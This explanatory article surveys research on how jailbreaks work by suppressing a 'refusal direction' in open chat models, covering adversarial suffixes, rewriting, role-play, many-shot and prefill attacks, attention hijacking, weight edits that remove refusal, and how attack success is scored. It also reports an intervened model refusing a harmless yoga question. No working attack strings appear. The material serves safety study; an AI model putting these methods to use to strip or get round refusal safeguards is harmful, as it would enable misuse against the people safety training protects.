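# Jailbreaks explained as suppression of the refusal direction

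## What are jailbreaks and the refusal direction?

Developers train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a change to the input that makes a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers can best study why jailbreaks work in open models, because anyone can download their weights and inspect their internal computations. In many of these models, a single direction in the internal activations controls refusal. Removing this direction stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. According to the suppression account, jailbreaks succeed because they lower the model's activation along this refusal direction.

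Five kinds of jailbreak recur in this research. An adversarial suffix is a string that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Attackers find these strings by automated search, and they are usually meaningless to a human reader. A rewriting or persuasion attack rephrases the request but keeps its aim, for example by arguing that the model should help. A role-play template is a ready-made text, often a piece of fiction or a character for the model to play, into which the attacker inserts the request. A many-shot prompt is a long prompt filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies prefill attacks.

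Some papers also use "jailbreak" for edits to a model's weights. These edits require access to the model's files and affect every request without changing its wording. They are useful for studying how refusal works, but they fall outside the definition above.

### How a chat model arrives at a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and updates it at every layer. This running vector is called the residual stream. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers, so it updates each token's vector 32 times before producing any output. An activation is the value of the residual stream, or of another internal quantity, at a given token and layer.

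Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update as two additions. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from token $i$ and the tokens before it. The MLP, a small neural network inside the layer, then processes only token $i$'s vector. Both steps add their output to the stream. Because the stream is a running sum, a researcher can measure how much any component has contributed along a given direction and subtract that contribution.

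After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Chat models wrap each request in a chat template, whose special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's turn begins. The template tokens between the request and the reply, called post-instruction tokens, are a natural place to look for refusal. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a token must come after the request to draw on all of it. Post-instruction tokens are also identical from one prompt to the next, so any difference between two prompts at the same template position does not come from different words at that position. The last prompt token matters most because the model predicts the first token of the reply from its vector, and refusals tend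 to begin with the same few words.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) tested how much these tokens matter by leaving them out. Llama 2 7B refused 100% of harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, with the post-instruction tokens and 85.3% without them. Llama 3 8B dropped from 96.0% to 58.9%, and Qwen2 7B from 98.0% to 81.3%. Some of the drop may come from the unusual format, since the models' chat training data includes these closing template tokens. Still, the result fits the idea that a good part of the refusal signal forms after the request ends.

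### Measuring and changing a direction

Many researchers suspect that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space, so that the strength of a concept corresponds to how far an activation extends along its direction. The simplest way to find a candidate direction is difference-in-means. The researcher runs the model on $n$ harmful prompts and $n$ harmless ones, records the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

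$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages. The vector $\hat{r}$ points in the same direction but has length 1.

Two quantities describe how strongly an activation $x$ expresses the direction. The projection is the length of its component along $\hat{r}$, with a minus sign if the component points the other way. The cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of the whole activation, and so always lies between −1 and 1:

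$$\text{projection} = \hat{r}^{\top}x, \qquad \text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\hat{r}^{\top}x}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

Researchers can also intervene while the model runs. Ablation removes the component along the direction and leaves everything else alone. Addition adds the full difference-in-means vector. Restoration resets the component to the value $p_0$ that it had on the unmodified harmful request:

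$$\text{ablation: } x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x, \qquad \text{addition: } x' = x + r, \qquad \text{restoration: } x' = x + (p_0 - \hat{r}^{\top}x)\,\hat{r}.$$

As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose that harmful prompts have an average activation of (4, 1) and harmless prompts an average of (0, 1). The difference is $r$ = (4, 0), so $\hat{r}$ = (1, 0), and the projection of any activation onto $\hat{r}$ is its first coordinate. One harmful request has an activation of (3.8, 1.5), so its projection is 3.8, close to the harmful average. Adding an adversarial suffix moves the activation to (0.4, 2.1). The projection is now 0.4, so along this direction the request looks like a harmless prompt.

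| Case | Activation | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (3.8, 1.5) | 3.8 | 0.93 |
| Same request after ablation | (0, 1.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Same request with a suffix | (0.4, 2.1) | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Request with suffix, after restoration | (3.8, 2.1) | 3.8 | 0.88 |
| Harmless request | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Harmless request after addition | (4.2, 0.9) | 4.2 | 0.98 |

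The cosine similarity can change while the projection stays the same. If a change to the prompt moved the harmful request to (3.8, 6), its projection would still be 3.8, but its cosine similarity would fall from 0.93 to about 0.54 because the activation would be longer. Papers on jailbreaks sometimes report one measure and sometimes the other, and a fall in cosine similarity alone does not show that the component along the refusal direction has shrunk.

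Another simplification in the example is that the harmless average has a projection of exactly zero onto the refusal direction, so ablation takes a harmful request to the harmless level. In a real model, the harmless average may have a nonzero projection, and ablation then removes more than the difference between the two groups.

### The evidence that one direction controls refusal

Difference-in-means was already a common technique when Arditi and colleagues applied it to refusal. They describe the background in a 2024 preview of their paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They first tried to trace refusal to a circuit of individual model components, but found only its rough outlines and turned to directions instead. Others had already steered models with directions. One group added a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B and raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage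 points. Another extracted a refusal direction that changed answers to multiple-choice questions but did not stop a model from refusing in free text. The main contribution of Arditi and colleagues was to show that removing one direction switches refusal off.

They studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed the averages from 128 harmful instructions from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

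This procedure gives one candidate vector for every combination of layer and post-instruction token, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues tested each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Each model starts most of its refusals with the same one or two tokens. To save computing time, they used the total probability $P$ of those tokens at the start of the reply to approximate the probability of a refusal. They then took the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not.

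The chosen vector was the one whose ablation brought this score lowest on the harmful prompts, among those that met three conditions. Adding the vector had to push the average score on harmless prompts above zero. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. The vector also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because directions in the final layers can lie close to particular output words, and removing one might only prevent the model from writing "I" at the start of "I cannot".

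In nine of the 13 models, the selected vector came from the last prompt token, and in the other four it came from a slightly earlier template token. The layers ranged from about a quarter to just over three quarters of the way through the model. Because each vector was chosen for how well it turned off refusal on the selection prompts, success on those prompts is weak evidence. The meaningful evidence is how well the vector worked on requests that were not used to find it.

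Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including malware, fraud and disinformation. They removed the direction at every layer and token position. Refusals fell and unsafe answers rose across the 13 models. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. To test addition, they gave the models 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca and added $r$ at all token positions, but only at the layer it came from. The models then refused instructions they normally follow. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

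A model might also stop refusing because it is damaged, so Arditi and colleagues tested what else ablation changed. They made the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no component could write to the direction, which has the same effect as ablation at every step, and then ran standard tests of ability. Llama 3 8B scored 65.0% instead of 65.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 74.3% instead of 75.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Most models showed similarly small changes, but Qwen 7B fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. The edited Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when the user asked for one, so the edit had not simply blocked certain phrases.

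The weakest results were for Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another test set. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests. With its default system prompt, which tells it to be safe and avoid harmful content, the rate was 22.6%. For Llama 2 70B, the rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. Qwen 7B still gave harmful answers to 75.5% of the requests when it received Llama 2's system prompt. An explicit instruction can apparently keep some models from complying even after the refusal direction is removed. However, the figures count only harmful answers, so they don't show how many of the other replies were refusals and how many were harmless for other reasons.

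Later studies have repeated both interventions, with results that vary by model. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) added its own version of a refusal direction to harmless Alpaca prompts, none of which the models had refused before. Llama 3.1 then refused 96% of them, Mistral 7B 42% and Qwen 2.5 18%. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that adding a refusal direction generally raises refusal, by an amount that depends heavily on the model family. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one direction is still enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests, though refusals in other contexts appear to require removing more. Removal is less effective on some newer models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found that,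 after direction-based removal, the newer model kept between 1 percentage point less refusal than the older one and 37 points more.

This evidence supports the claim that one direction strongly controls refusal of harmful requests in many open chat models, though calling it a "switch" would overstate its effect in some of them. Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to proprietary models or to much larger ones.

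### What the direction stands for

The refusal direction is named for what it does when researchers intervene on it. Arditi and colleagues say it is unclear what the direction represents. It might represent "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name.

Arditi and colleagues' method makes it hard to tell whether the direction represents refusal or the harmfulness of the request. The models refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations mixes the content of the request with the model's response to it. Arditi and colleagues also took the direction from several chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no chat or safety training and do not refuse by default. The base models' activations also had a high cosine similarity with the direction on harmful prompts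 and a low one on harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training uses a representation that already exists. If so, the direction probably began as something other than refusal, and harmfulness is an obvious candidate.

Choosing different prompts can reduce the ambiguity. *ALTSTEER* (2026) computes the difference in means between harmful requests that a model refused and harmful requests that it answered. Since both groups are harmful, the difference should reflect refusal more than harmful content. Researchers call the direction from either procedure the "refusal direction", though the two may be different vectors.

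### How researchers score refusals and attacks

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model gave a harmful answer. The judge may be a list of phrases, a classifier or another language model. Since an attacker can try more than once, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the rate for $n$ requests with up to $K$ attempts each as

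$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge accepts at least one of the replies to request } i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The number of attempts has a large effect. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Arditi and colleagues avoided this complication in their tests by always letting the model choose its most probable next token, which gives one reply per prompt.

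The simplest way to check whether a model refused is to search its reply for refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues used a list of twelve, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of them. Because they knew this could mislead, they also ran each reply through Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. Their paper shows cases in which the two scores disagree. When a user asked an edited model for proof that the Earth is flat, the model politely explained that the Earth is round. The reply contained no refusal phrase, but it was not harmful either. Another edited model opened with a standard refusal and then outlined the harmful plan anyway, so the phrase list counted the reply as a refusal even though the model had complied.

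Errors of this sort are common enough to change results. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a phrase list with the consensus of two human annotators on 200 replies from 32 models. The phrase list missed 41 of the 94 refusals the annotators identified, mostly because the model had declined in indirect language. Each missed refusal counts as a successful attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that any judge that accepts failed or inadequate replies inflates the attack success rate, and that judges vary widely in how well they agree with human labels.

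Nguyen and colleagues give the most extreme example. They tested eight attacks on three open models, with 50 harmful requests per model. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Judged by phrase matching, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), the highest rate of the eight. They then had a language model judge the replies using the StrongREJECT criteria. StrongREJECT gives any refusal a zero and rates other answers from 1 to 5 on how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) they are, for a score of $(s + c - 2)/8$. Counting scores above 0.5 as successes, they found that the translation attack succeeded in only 4 of 150 cases (2.7%), the lowest rate. They also read 50 of the final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 translated the request back into English without answering it, which explains part of the gap.

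Stricter judges also make errors. A classifier in the same study counted no successes for an attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction, while 37.3% of cases met the StrongREJECT criteria for success. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these replies, so they could not tell which judge was right.

The choice of judge affects what a study can show about the suppression account. Ablation and phrase matching both concern refusal, and a model can stop refusing without giving harmful help. If a study scores success with a phrase list and finds that prompts with a low projection on the refusal direction "succeed", it has linked the direction only to the absence of refusal phrases. Testing whether the same prompts yield harmful answers requires a judge that evaluates content.

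### From the direction to jailbreaks

Ablation intervenes directly on the model's internals, which someone who only types a prompt cannot do. According to the suppression account, jailbreaks cause a similar change through the prompt. In the two-dimensional example, this would mean that the suffix works because it lowers the projection from 3.8 to 0.4, and that the shift in the other coordinate from 1.5 to 2.1 matters little. Researchers can test this by restoring the projection to 3.8 while keeping the suffix in the prompt. If the account is right, the model should refuse again.

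This explanation of jailbreaks began with an experiment by Arditi and colleagues on one suffix in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) generalizes from it that a suffix found by searching over inputs has the same effect as ablating the refusal direction from the model's activations. The main revision since then is that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues found, and that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

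## How does an adversarial suffix lower the refusal direction?

The suppression account comes from an experiment by Arditi and colleagues on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a 24-layer model. They ran an automated search on the model to produce 100 adversarial suffixes, each aimed at a single harmful request, and chose the one that worked on a wide range of requests. They wanted to study more suffixes and models, but had trouble finding suffixes that work on many prompts and transfer to other models.

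They then collected 128 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and HarmBench that the model refuses. They ran the model on each request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. For comparison, they also ran it on 128 harmless Alpaca instructions that it answers. In every run, they recorded the last prompt token's activation at each layer and computed its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. They had taken this model's refusal direction from the same token position, about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

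The cosine similarity was very high for the harmful requests alone and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to roughly the level of the harmless instructions. The paper gives this result for the 128 requests together, so it does not show whether the similarity fell further on requests where the suffix succeeded than where it failed.

The random suffix controls for the effects of adding text. Any string of meaningless tokens after the request makes the prompt longer, separates the request from the template tokens, and gives the model an unusual input. Any of these changes might lower the cosine similarity. A random suffix of equal length makes the same changes, but it was not selected for making the model comply. Without this control, Arditi and colleagues could not have separated the adversarial suffix's particular effect from the effect of adding text. Drawing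 a new random suffix for each request also keeps the comparison from depending on one odd string.

This control does not show which property of the adversarial suffix lowers the refusal direction. For example, suffixes found by search can contain fragments that resemble instructions, while random tokens rarely do.

### From the request to the end of the prompt

Tokens cannot attend to later ones, and a suffix comes after the request, so the activations over the request's own tokens are exactly the same with the suffix as without it. The refusal direction is strongly active over those tokens in both cases. The difference appears at the template tokens that follow the suffix, where the direction is much weaker. The suffix therefore leaves the signal intact over the request but weakens its transmission to the end of the prompt. (An attack that places text before the request can also change the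 activations over the request, so this argument does not cover it.)

This transmission happens in the attention steps, each of which has several attention heads working in parallel. A head gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It then takes some information from each token, combines it according to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream.

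To find out which heads carry the refusal signal, Arditi and colleagues used direct feature attribution, which measures how much each component writes along a chosen direction. The method relies on the residual stream being a running sum. If $x$ is the last token's activation at some layer, $x^{(1)}$ its starting value, and $o_c$ the output of each earlier head or MLP at that token, then

$$\hat{r}^{\top}x = \hat{r}^{\top}x^{(1)} + \sum_{c}\hat{r}^{\top}o_c .$$

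Each term $\hat{r}^{\top}o_c$ is one component's direct contribution to the projection. In the invented example from the previous section, a harmful request had a projection of 3.8. Eight heads might account for 2.9 of this and everything else for 0.9. If a suffix cut both shares to 0.2, the projection would fall to 0.4, and most of the drop would come from the eight heads. The attribution is "direct" because it doesn't count information from a head that a later component turns into refusal.

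Arditi and colleagues picked the eight heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction on harmful requests. The adversarial suffix sharply reduced these heads' output along that direction, compared with both the bare request and the request plus a random suffix. Heads chosen for their high output on one kind of prompt will tend to have lower output on any other kind, and the random suffix shows how much of the reduction comes from this selection effect.

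The output may fall because these heads attend less to the request, which contains the harmful content. When the adversarial suffix is added, much of their attention moves from the request, where it normally goes, to the suffix. Each head's attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to the suffix leaves less for other text. Arditi and colleagues say that the suffix "hijacks" the attention of these heads. This shift is consistent with the fall in output, but they did not report forcing the attention back onto the request to see whether the model would refuse again. The output might also fall because of what the heads read from the suffix, and attention weights alone cannot rule that out.

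### Does the projection fall, or only the cosine similarity?

The main result is a fall in cosine similarity, which can happen without a fall in the projection. If a suffix moved the harmful request in the example from (3.8, 1.5) to (3.8, 9), the projection would stay at 3.8, but the cosine similarity would drop from 0.93 to 0.39, which would look like suppression when plotted.

For the residual stream at the last token, Arditi and colleagues report only cosine similarity, not the projections or the lengths of the activations. For the eight heads, they report projections of each head's output, which, unlike cosine similarity, cannot be lowered by growth elsewhere in the stream. These heads therefore do write less along the refusal direction. Other heads or MLPs could in principle make up the loss, so the head results make a fall in the total projection likely but do not measure it.

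The size of the drop in cosine similarity also suggests that the suffix reduces the projection onto the refusal direction. If the projection stayed fixed, the activation in the example would have to become about 2.4 times as long for the cosine similarity to fall from 0.93 to 0.39, and more than nine times as long for it to fall to 0.1. It would be surprising if one short adversarial suffix lengthened the activation this much while a random suffix of the same length did not.

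Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers a single model and a single suffix and does not amount to a full account of the mechanism. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, address both the narrow sample and the choice of measure. They generated 100 suffixes for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, which makes 10,000 suffixes per model, on four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. For each suffix and request they computed two quantities. The "suffix push" is the amount by which the suffix lowers the activation's product with the refusal direction. The "orthogonal shift" is the distance the activation moves in all other directions:

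$$\text{push} = \hat{r}^{\top}x_{\text{plain}} - \hat{r}^{\top}x_{\text{suffix}}, \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \big\lVert (x_{\text{suffix}} - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x_{\text{suffix}}) - (x_{\text{plain}} - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x_{\text{plain}}) \big\rVert .$$

(Ball and colleagues compute the push with the full difference-in-means vector instead of $\hat{r}$, so their value differs by a constant factor within each model.) In the example, the two quantities distinguish cases that cosine similarity does not.

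| Change to the harmful request (3.8, 1.5) | Cosine similarity | Push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to (0.4, 2.1) | 0.93 → 0.19 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Moves to (3.8, 9) | 0.93 → 0.39 | 0 | 7.5 |

Ball and colleagues then asked which suffixes transfer, meaning that they work on requests other than the one they were made for. These were mainly the suffixes with a large push. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and its importance varied by model. Requests were also easier to jailbreak when their activations were less aligned with the refusal direction before any suffix was added, as expected if suffixes work by suppressing that direction. For example, if a model complied whenever the projection fell below 2, a request that started at 2.5 would need a push of just over 0.5, while one that started at 3.8 would need just over 1.8.

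The subject of the request mattered much less. Across 990,000 combinations of suffix and new request per model, similarity in meaning between the new request and the one the suffix was made for accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

Ball and colleagues scored the replies with a language-model judge that agreed with human labels 98.65% of the time, so these results measure harmful answers and not only missing refusal phrases. The results are good evidence that the projection falls and that the size of the fall matters. But the relation is statistical, and a suffix that produces a large push may also do other things that help it succeed.

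### Blocking the path from the suffix

Arditi and colleagues saw attention move to the suffix but did not test whether the attack depends on that shift. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested this in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, mostly on Gemma 2 2B. They made more than 1,000 suffixes with the same search method and combined them with 741 harmful requests.

They sampled 1,000 successful jailbreaks from the resulting prompts and, in every layer, blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. The model consistently refused when the template tokens before the reply were blocked. Blocking other groups, such as the opening words of the reply, made the attack fail only occasionally.

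The suffix evidently does more at the template tokens than get the model to begin with words of agreement. To test whether those words alone explain the attacks' success, Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied them directly and blocked the same path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the previously successful attacks still failed.

They also ran the test in reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same harmful request, but the attack had failed in one and succeeded in the other. They copied the attention steps' output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and in most cases the model then complied. Because blocking the path also stops most attacks, the two tests together support the attention explanation much more strongly than the weights alone could. They also justify measuring the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, as Arditi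 and colleagues did.

Attention weights say how much a head draws on a token but not what it takes from it. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output of the attention step. If $y$ is the total attention output at the last prompt token in some layer, and $y_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, the "dominance" of that group is

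$$D_T = \frac{y_T^{\top}y}{\lVert y\rVert^2} .$$

The dominance scores of all tokens add up to 1. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after about layer 7 of Gemma 2, and an adversarial suffix dominated the output from about layer 15. Across 30 harmful requests, adversarial suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other suffixes, and the requests themselves contributed very little when the attack succeeded.

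Arditi and colleagues' random control could not show whether any text that reads like an instruction would have the same effect as an adversarial suffix. The other suffixes in this comparison included random text, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, forceful but harmless instructions, and handwritten jailbreak instructions. Text that merely reads like an instruction did not dominate the attention output as much as the adversarial suffixes did.

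Suffixes also differ in how widely they work. Most of the suffixes made for Gemma 2 succeeded on more than 2% of the requests, and the best on 20% to 60%. Suffixes with higher dominance tended to work on more requests. In a sample of 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest, and a smaller test on Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave 0.62. The relation also held among attacks that ended in refusal, so strong dominance is not just a by-product of compliance. A correlation of this size still leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained. Arditi and colleagues chose the suffix in their 2024 experiment because it worked on many requests, so the correlation also suggests that this suffix was not typical.

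Dominance measures a contribution to the whole attention output, whereas direct feature attribution measures a contribution to the refusal direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the link between these measures, and the role of the MLPs, for future work. Their results explain how a suffix could crowd out the request, and with it the refusal signal, but do not trace the fall in projection onto the refusal direction.

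### Heads that keep writing to the direction

The 2024 experiment covered only the eight heads with the largest direct contributions. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, examined every head up to the layer from which they took the refusal direction, in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They also traced the direction backwards through the attention heads, so that an early head's measured contribution includes signals that later heads pass on, which direct feature attribution would miss.

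In Llama 3, the attack made 21 of the 416 attention heads contribute less towards refusal and 17 contribute more. In Llama 2, it weakened the contribution of 20 of the 480 heads and strengthened that of 19. Most of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened ones were mainly in the middle layers. A further 80 heads in Llama 3 and 43 in Llama 2 distinguished harmful from harmless requests and changed little under attack.

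The difference between the suppressed and strengthened heads came from the attack text. Tokens from the original request contributed about equally to both groups, but tokens from the attack pushed the suppressed heads down by about 1.5 standard deviations and the strengthened heads up by about the same amount. For the suppressed heads, this fits the attention results. The request still supplies its signal, but the attack text outweighs it.

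To test whether suppressing a few heads is enough to stop refusal, Yin and colleagues lowered the output of those heads while the model processed harmful requests with no attack. The attack success rate rose from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama 3 and 83.7% in Llama 2. Lowering just eight heads gave 95.0% and 81.6%, while lowering the same number of randomly chosen heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. This shows that weakening a small set of heads can stop refusal, but Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only this way.

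Their evidence that the refusal signal survives in the middle layers is harder to interpret. The average strength of the heads' activity there was 44% lower under attack than on plain harmful requests in Llama 2, and 28% lower in Llama 3, so much of it remained. But the average uses absolute values, which count a strong push away from refusal the same as a strong push towards it. The total projection could therefore have fallen by much more than 44% or 28%.

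The sample also limits what we can conclude about suffixes. Yin and colleagues started with about 10,000 attack attempts and kept only those that succeeded on a request the model had refused, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. The pairs include adversarial suffixes, many-shot prompts and other kinds of jailbreak, and the head counts combine them all. Suffixes alone might suppress a different set of heads, or leave fewer of them active.

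## Do other kinds of jailbreak have the same effect?

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim for the suppression account. They argue that very different attacks share "a universal mechanism", which is to remove the refusal direction's component from the activations of a harmful request.

They tested four attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. GCG automatically searches for adversarial suffixes. PAIR has a second language model keep rewriting the request until the target model complies. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a prompt and keeps the variants that work best. HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of handwritten templates collected from real use.

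### The shift from plain to jailbroken prompts

Yu and colleagues applied each attack to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and kept the prompts that produced a harmful answer, as judged by HarmBench's own classifier. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of the user's turn and subtracted the average for the plain requests from the average for the jailbroken versions. This gives the mean shift $s$ for an attack:

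$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum x_{\text{jailbroken}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum x_{\text{plain}}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{-\hat{r}^{\top}s}{\lVert s\rVert}.$$

The alignment is the cosine similarity between the shift and the reversed refusal direction. It is 1 if the attack only lowers the projection onto the refusal direction, and around 0 if it moves the activation in an unrelated direction. Arditi and colleagues used one direction per model, but Yu and colleagues computed a separate one for each layer, from 500 AdvBench requests and 500 Alpaca instructions.

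The alignment measures where the shift points and not how far it goes. The invented harmful request from the earlier sections, at (3.8, 1.5), shows the difference:

| The attack moves the request to | Shift | Fall in projection | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 2.1) | (−3.4, 0.6) | 3.4 | 0.98 |
| (0.4, 9) | (−3.4, 7.5) | 3.4 | 0.41 |
| (3.4, 1.5) | (−0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 1.00 |

The second attack suppresses refusal as much as the first but has much lower alignment, because it also changes many other things. The third has perfect alignment but barely lowers the projection.

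For comparison, Yu and colleagues split the pooled harmful and harmless prompts at random into two groups and used the difference between the group averages as a random direction. All four attacks aligned with the reversed refusal direction significantly better than chance on all three models. The alignment appeared at every layer except the earliest. A two-dimensional plot of the activations shows the jailbroken prompts moving closer to the harmless Alpaca instructions in the later layers.

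A random direction is a fairly weak baseline. In Llama 3 8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, two unrelated directions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine similarity of 0.3 between the shift and the refusal direction would be far above chance, yet only 9% of the shift's squared length would lie along the refusal direction. Other meaningful directions might also align with the shift just as well. For instance, jailbroken prompts are usually longer than plain requests, so a direction that tracks prompt length might do so.

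### Why failed attempts matter

The shifts come only from attacks that succeeded. Yu and colleagues do not report how many there were, but they do give each attack's success rate on another set of 400 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, averaged over three judges. Applying those rates to 400 requests gives a rough idea of the numbers behind each average:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | HumanJailbreaks |
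|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 108 | 120 | 8 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 254 | 279 | 310 | 292 |
| Gemma 7B | 246 | 154 | 52 | 105 |

The true counts could be quite different, since the requests and judges differ. But AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3 was only 2.07%, so its average shift on that model may be based on a handful of prompts.

Some of the successes may not be jailbreaks, because the models already answered some requests without an attack, so there was no refusal to suppress. With no attack, Mistral gave harmful answers to 41.1% of the requests, Gemma to 28.7% and Llama 3 to 10.4%. Yu and colleagues do not mention excluding these requests.

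The larger problem is the lack of failed attempts to compare the shifts with. Suppose that successful PAIR prompts lower the average projection from 3.8 to 0.6. If failed PAIR prompts lower it only to 3.0, the size of the fall helps explain which attempts succeed. If failed prompts lower it to 0.7, PAIR's rewriting lowers the projection whether or not the attack succeeds, and something else determines whether the model complies. A plot of only the successful attacks would look the same in both cases.

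The data for this comparison should be easy to get, because roughly seven in ten GCG and PAIR attempts on Llama 3 failed. Ideally, it would compare a success and a failure of the same attack on the same request, which would keep the subject and style of the prompt roughly constant. Some evidence of this kind already exists for adversarial suffixes, since Arditi and colleagues included random suffixes and the 2025 study of suffix transfer found that a larger push goes with more success. Yu and colleagues offer nothing comparable for rewritten requests or templates.

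### Restoring the refusal component

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the attacks still work when they cannot lower the projection. They took the successful prompts from all four attacks and had each model answer them again. This time, they reset the component along the refusal direction to its average value on the original harmful requests:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x + \bar{p}\,\hat{r}, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \hat{r}^{\top}x_{\text{plain}} .$$

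Everything else the attack changed stayed in place. HarmBench's classifier then judged the new answers. Yu and colleagues plot the attack success rates before and after restoration, and report that it "effectively disables all attacks" on all three models.

This differs slightly from the restoration defined earlier, which resets each request to its own original value. If the average is 3.8, a request that started at 2.5 and fell to 0.4 under attack ends up at 3.8, so the model gets a stronger refusal signal than it had before the attack. Restoring each request to its own original value would be a fairer test.

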